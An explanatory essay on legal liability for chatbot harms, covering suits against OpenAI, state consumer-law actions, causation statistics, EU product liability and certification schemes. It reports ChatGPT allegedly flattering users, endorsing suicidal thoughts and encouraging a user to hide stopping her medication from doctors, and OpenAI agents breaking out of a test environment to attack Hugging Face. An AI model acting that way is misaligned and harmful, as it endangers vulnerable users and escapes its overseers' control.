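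On 3 February 2026, in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy ordered California courts to coordinate the Raine case with similar suits. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the proceeding covers twelve suits, which allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts or worsened users' mental health. Coordination lets one judge manage shared evidence and legal questions, but it does not decide whether any allegation is true.

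Four of the cases raise the problem of intent again. According to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), they use a theory called *negligence per se*, under which breaking a safety law counts as carelessness. The law here is California's ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. If a model learned to encourage a user because encouragement had earned approval, the claimants would struggle to show that anyone at OpenAI deliberately encouraged the user. An ordinary negligence claim would not require them to prove intent.

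More suits followed in October 2026. One concerns Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15, and two allege that months of psychological manipulation by ChatGPT caused psychosis, according to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026). Press reports up to early December mention no verdict or settlement in the Raine case.

### Whether the chatbot made the difference

A lawsuit by the parents of Bowen Wan closely resembles the invented case of the blood-pressure tablets. Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026. Her parents allege that ChatGPT helped her stop her medication, encouraged her to hide this from her doctors and praised her for declining a blood test, according to Khaama Press' *Parents Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT Epilepsy Medication Advice*.

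Wan's parents have to establish a causal link between the chatbot's replies and her decision to stop her medication, and another between that decision and her death. Wan reportedly already had a reason to stop, because she feared the medication was affecting her speech and thinking. The medical examiner recorded sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, a known complication of the condition. Her parents allege that stopping the medication contributed, but no court has decided that it did.

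Statistics alone often cannot prove that flattery changed a particular person's decision. In most civil cases, a claimant must show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose 1,000 people tell an honest assistant that they want to stop taking their tablets, and 100 of them stop. Among 1,000 similar people who tell a flattering assistant, 150 stop. If flattery never dissuades anyone from stopping, it accounts for 50 of the 150 cases. The chance that it caused any one of them is therefore a third, so all 150 people would lose without other evidence.

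If flattery multiplies the number of people who stop by *r*, the chance that it caused a given case is

(r − 1) / r.

This exceeds one half only if r is greater than 2. A developer's assistant could increase the number of people who stop by 90 per cent, and no claimant could win on these figures alone.

Chat records can provide the missing evidence. If the man wrote that he was undecided, received praise and then said he had thrown the tablets away, a court could find that the praise probably led him to do it. Records are less helpful when an assistant leaves something out, because they do not show what the user would have done with that information.

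### The states' lawsuits

A state can avoid much of this difficulty by suing over what a company told the public. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. They used the same lawyers and many of the same passages but filed in separate state courts (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Judges may therefore reach different conclusions about the same conduct.

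The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, particularly to parents. They say ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions, and assisted with or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also cite its flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company worked to manipulate users and make them dependent. TheWrap reports that the states want financial penalties and changes to OpenAI's safety practices, and that Arkansas also wants limits on testing advanced AI until OpenAI adds safeguards.

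Designed dependence is harder to prove than misleading claims. OpenAI has said that it did not intend GPT-4o's flattery, and a court might believe it. But a company can still mislead people about a fault it did not intend. A state could compare OpenAI's public statements about testing with its admission that it had no specific launch test for sycophancy before the GPT-4o update. The comparison works best with precise statements, since courts often find that no reasonable customer relies on vague praise of a product.

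In response, OpenAI said it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them, and it called for policies that cover the whole industry. It had introduced a version for teenagers with stronger safeguards in August 2026, and Arab News notes that the states' allegations may all concern events before then. The new version could weaken the case for a court order to change the product, though it would not excuse any earlier deception. The states doubt that the current version is safer, and Common Sense Media found that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

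OpenAI also says that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). An average is a poor measure of dependence. If 2 per cent of teenagers used it for five hours a day and the rest for nine minutes, the average would still be below 15 minutes.

Other states have also sued OpenAI. Florida sued in June, and a federal judge later sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026). Texas alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as reliable without adequate safeguards (FOX 7 Austin, *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*). Oregon filed a $2 billion suit over children's safety on 17 November (Konnath, *OpenAI Hit With $2B Suit From Ore. Over Kid Safety Concerns*, 2026).

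California's 16 November lawsuit against OpenAI concerns hacking, but its argument about foreseeability also applies to manipulation. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. OpenAI described such conduct as dangerous actions "that no human directed". The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to use a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

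Bonta's argument is about what people decided before the system acted. By the same reasoning, a developer could be held responsible for a compliment it didn't predict if it could have predicted that training on thumbs-up ratings would produce flattery. OpenAI objects that California has singled it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That objection may help OpenAI argue that it met the industry's usual standard of care, but it also suggests the danger was well known.

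IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* noted that no court had ruled on California's claims when the state filed them, and reports up to early December mention no decision on the merits of any of these state suits. Two related cases suggest what the states might achieve. In August 2026, Meta settled claims by nearly every state for $18 billion and promised stronger protections for children. In March, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. But social media companies chose those features, so the verdict does not settle how a jury would treat a habit that a model learned.

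Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) write in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* that the eight states "did not wait for federal artificial intelligence rules". Consumer law lets the states act now, but companies will not know exactly what it requires of a chatbot until courts rule.

### Developer, deployer and user

In most of these cases, the company that trained the model also offers the chatbot to the public. The subscription assistant has a separate developer and deployer, so a court would have to divide the blame.

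| Party | What it knows | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | How it trained and tested the model | The objective, the training data and updates |
| Insurer (deployer) | Its customers and what it sells them | Instructions, advertising and permitted subjects |
| Customer (user) | His own health and finances | Whether to follow the advice |

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in regulated fields such as finance and data protection. Regulators usually hold a firm responsible because it can predict and control the risks of its business. A bank or insurer that uses someone else's AI system may be unable to do either. It may not know about faults in the model, and the developer does not know how the firm will use the model. Some faults appear only when the model is combined with a firm's instructions and data, so no party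 could have found them alone.

Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated firm primarily responsible but also hold suppliers accountable. Each supplier's share of the responsibility would depend on how much it contributed to the risk, what it knew, how much control it had and how able it was to prevent harm. Microsoft funded the research, although the proposal would extend regulation to AI suppliers like Microsoft.

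A regulated firm cannot always avoid responsibility by blaming its software. The Dutch tax authority used a scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the data protection regulator rejected this defence. Data protection law requires a particular result, that processing is lawful, whatever the reason for a failure, whereas a duty of care requires only reasonable precautions. Reed and colleagues add that even duties to achieve a result become less strict in practice, because regulators tend to be lenient with firms that followed official guidance.

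Liability can also discourage firms from monitoring their assistants, because close monitoring creates evidence that a firm knew about a fault. A firm that barely monitors can plausibly say it didn't know. Courts can reduce this incentive by treating the failure to run an obvious test as carelessness in itself. An insurer, for example, would then gain no legal advantage by refusing to check whether its assistant flatters customers who ask about medication.

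If the man with the stroke lost €100,000, a court might assign 50 per cent of the blame to the developer for training on ratings, 30 per cent to the insurer for advertising the assistant as a source of health advice, and 20 per cent to the man for ignoring a warning to consult his doctor. The companies would then owe him €80,000. If the insurer were bankrupt and each company had to pay only its own share, he would get €50,000. Under *joint and several liability*, he could collect the full €80,000 from the developer, which would have to try to recover €30,000 from the insurer.

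A court should be cautious about blaming the user. If he ignored a clear warning from his doctor, lower damages may be fair. But if the assistant learned in training to win his trust, that trust is part of the harm and is a weak excuse for the company that profited from it.

### Europe's revised product liability law

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, removes several of these obstacles. It covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, the date by which member states had to write it into national law. The 1985 rules still apply to earlier products.

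The directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether a customer installs it or uses it online. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially. A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider foreseeable uses and the effect of a product's ability to learn after release. A developer remains responsible for defects that its updates introduce.

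Two provisions make the claimant's task easier. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as records of how the product was trained and tested. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect, a causal link or both if she shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The company can rebut these presumptions.

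In most member states, a developer can still escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. That defence would be weak if the defect were flattery learned from ratings, because this problem is now well documented.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and the loss of private data. The man with the stroke could therefore make a claim under it. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, so the customer who lost about €8,700 in retirement savings would have to use national law on negligence, contracts or misleading sales practices.

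It is also uncertain how the directive applies to bad advice. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice decided a case about a newspaper column that recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a skin reaction, but the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product because the fault lay in the advice, not the paper. The revised directive also excludes information as such. A chatbot developer could argue that a wrong answer is only information, while a claimant would reply that software that regularly generates dangerous advice is itself defective. The claimant's argument is stronger when training has produced a pattern of dangerous advice than when the assistant makes a single mistake.

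The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped with some claims outside this regime. It would have covered cases in which national law requires fault. Courts would have presumed that a developer's breach of a relevant duty of care caused an AI system's output if the claimant showed that the breach occurred, that it had probably influenced the output, and that the output had harmed her. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and did so later that year.

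### A safeguard worth €100,000

Whether such rules of proof prevent harm depends on what a developer expects to pay. Suppose a safeguard costs €60,000 and reduces the chance of a €10 million harm from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The expected harm falls from €200,000 to €100,000, so society gains more from the safeguard than it costs.

If the developer must compensate every victim regardless of fault, the safeguard also saves it €100,000, so the developer installs it. If only one victim in ten can prove the case, the developer would pay €1 million instead of €10 million. The safeguard then saves it only 1 per cent of €1 million, or €10,000, so the developer leaves it out.

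| Rule | Developer's payment if harm occurs | Saving from the safeguard | Installs it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every victim can prove the case | €10 million | €100,000 | Yes |
| One victim in ten can | €1 million | €10,000 | No |
| One in ten can, and courts award eight times the loss | €8 million | €80,000 | Yes |
| An eased burden of proof lets seven in ten succeed | €7 million | €70,000 | Yes |
| Three in ten succeed, and courts award three times the loss | €9 million | €90,000 | Yes |
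| One in ten succeeds, and a state imposes a €6 million penalty | €7 million | €70,000 | Yes |

The developer has a financial reason to install the safeguard when the share of victims who win in court, multiplied by the multiple of their losses that courts award, exceeds 0.6. Negligence law would create a somewhat stronger incentive, because a developer that installs the safeguard has taken due care and owes nothing if harm still occurs. If one victim in ten could prove the case, installing the safeguard would save the developer €20,000, which is still too little to justify it financially.

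Higher damages can be set too high. If courts award ten times the loss because they believe one victim in ten wins compensation, but half do, the developer expects to pay €50 million when harm occurs. It would then spend up to €500,000 on a safeguard worth €100,000, or withdraw a useful product. Easing the burden of proof would let some people win compensation for harm the assistant did not cause. If the developer has to pay them whether or not it installs the safeguard, those payments raise its costs without making anyone safer.

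Easing the victim's burden of proof suits unintended manipulation better. The developer holds the training records and can run comparisons that victims cannot, so a presumption against it that it can rebut gives it a reason to look for faults and keep good records.

### Companies that cannot pay

Neither remedy works on a company with too little money. Suppose the developer owns only €3 million. Even if every victim wins and damages are multiplied, it cannot pay more than that. The safeguard then reduces its expected payments by only 1 per cent of €3 million, or €30,000, so the developer does not spend €60,000 on it. The safeguard would pay for itself only if the developer had more than €6 million at risk.

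Economists call this the *judgment-proof problem*, and Mitja Kovač applies it to AI in his book *Judgement-Proof Robots and Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Making an AI system legally responsible for its own actions would create an extreme version of the problem, because software normally owns nothing it could pay with. Holding a better-funded company jointly liable would help some victims. Another remedy is to require developers to hold enough assets or insurance before releasing a system.

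Insurance gives a developer a reason to be careful only if the premium reflects the developer's precautions. An insurer that could verify the safeguard might reduce the annual premium by up to €100,000. If the insurer could not tell safe assistants from manipulative ones, it would charge the same premium for both, and the developer would again save money by leaving the safeguard out. The tests and audit records that help regulators would therefore also help insurers.

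### Scherer's certificates

A government can also use liability to persuade developers to submit to safety checks. Scherer's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016) proposed that a new agency certify AI systems. Companies that made or operated certified systems would have limited liability. Those with uncertified systems could still sell them, but would face *strict liability*, meaning they would have to pay for harm even if they had been careful.

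The proposal assigns each institution the work it does best. Legislators set the general aims, specialists at the agency write the safety standards, and courts allocate responsibility after harm occurs. Unlike under licensing, a slow or overcautious agency cannot keep a product off the market, because a developer confident in its assistant can release it without a certificate and accept the greater legal risk.

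A certificate is worth more to a developer that expects to lose more in lawsuits. In the safeguard example, an uncertified developer without the safeguard expects to pay €200,000 if every victim can prove the case. If certification requires the safeguard and removes all liability, the developer gains by spending €60,000 to get certified. If only one victim in ten can sue successfully, certification saves just €20,000, less than it costs, so the developer won't seek it. Strict liability would help more victims succeed because they would not have to prove carelessness, but they would still have to discover the manipulation and prove that it harmed them. Scherer's proposal would therefore work better alongside rules that make causation easier to prove. A company with almost no assets would still have little reason to apply for certification.

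Certification also shifts risk to users if the agency's test is poor. If OpenAI had used its own tests to get its flattering GPT-4o update certified, the certificate would have limited its liability for the fault those tests missed. To prevent this, a law could withdraw the protection if a developer hid unfavourable results, and require a new check whenever the developer changed the training objective. The law could also preserve full liability for harm that the certification tests did not examine, so that a developer certified for accuracy would still be liable for manipulation.
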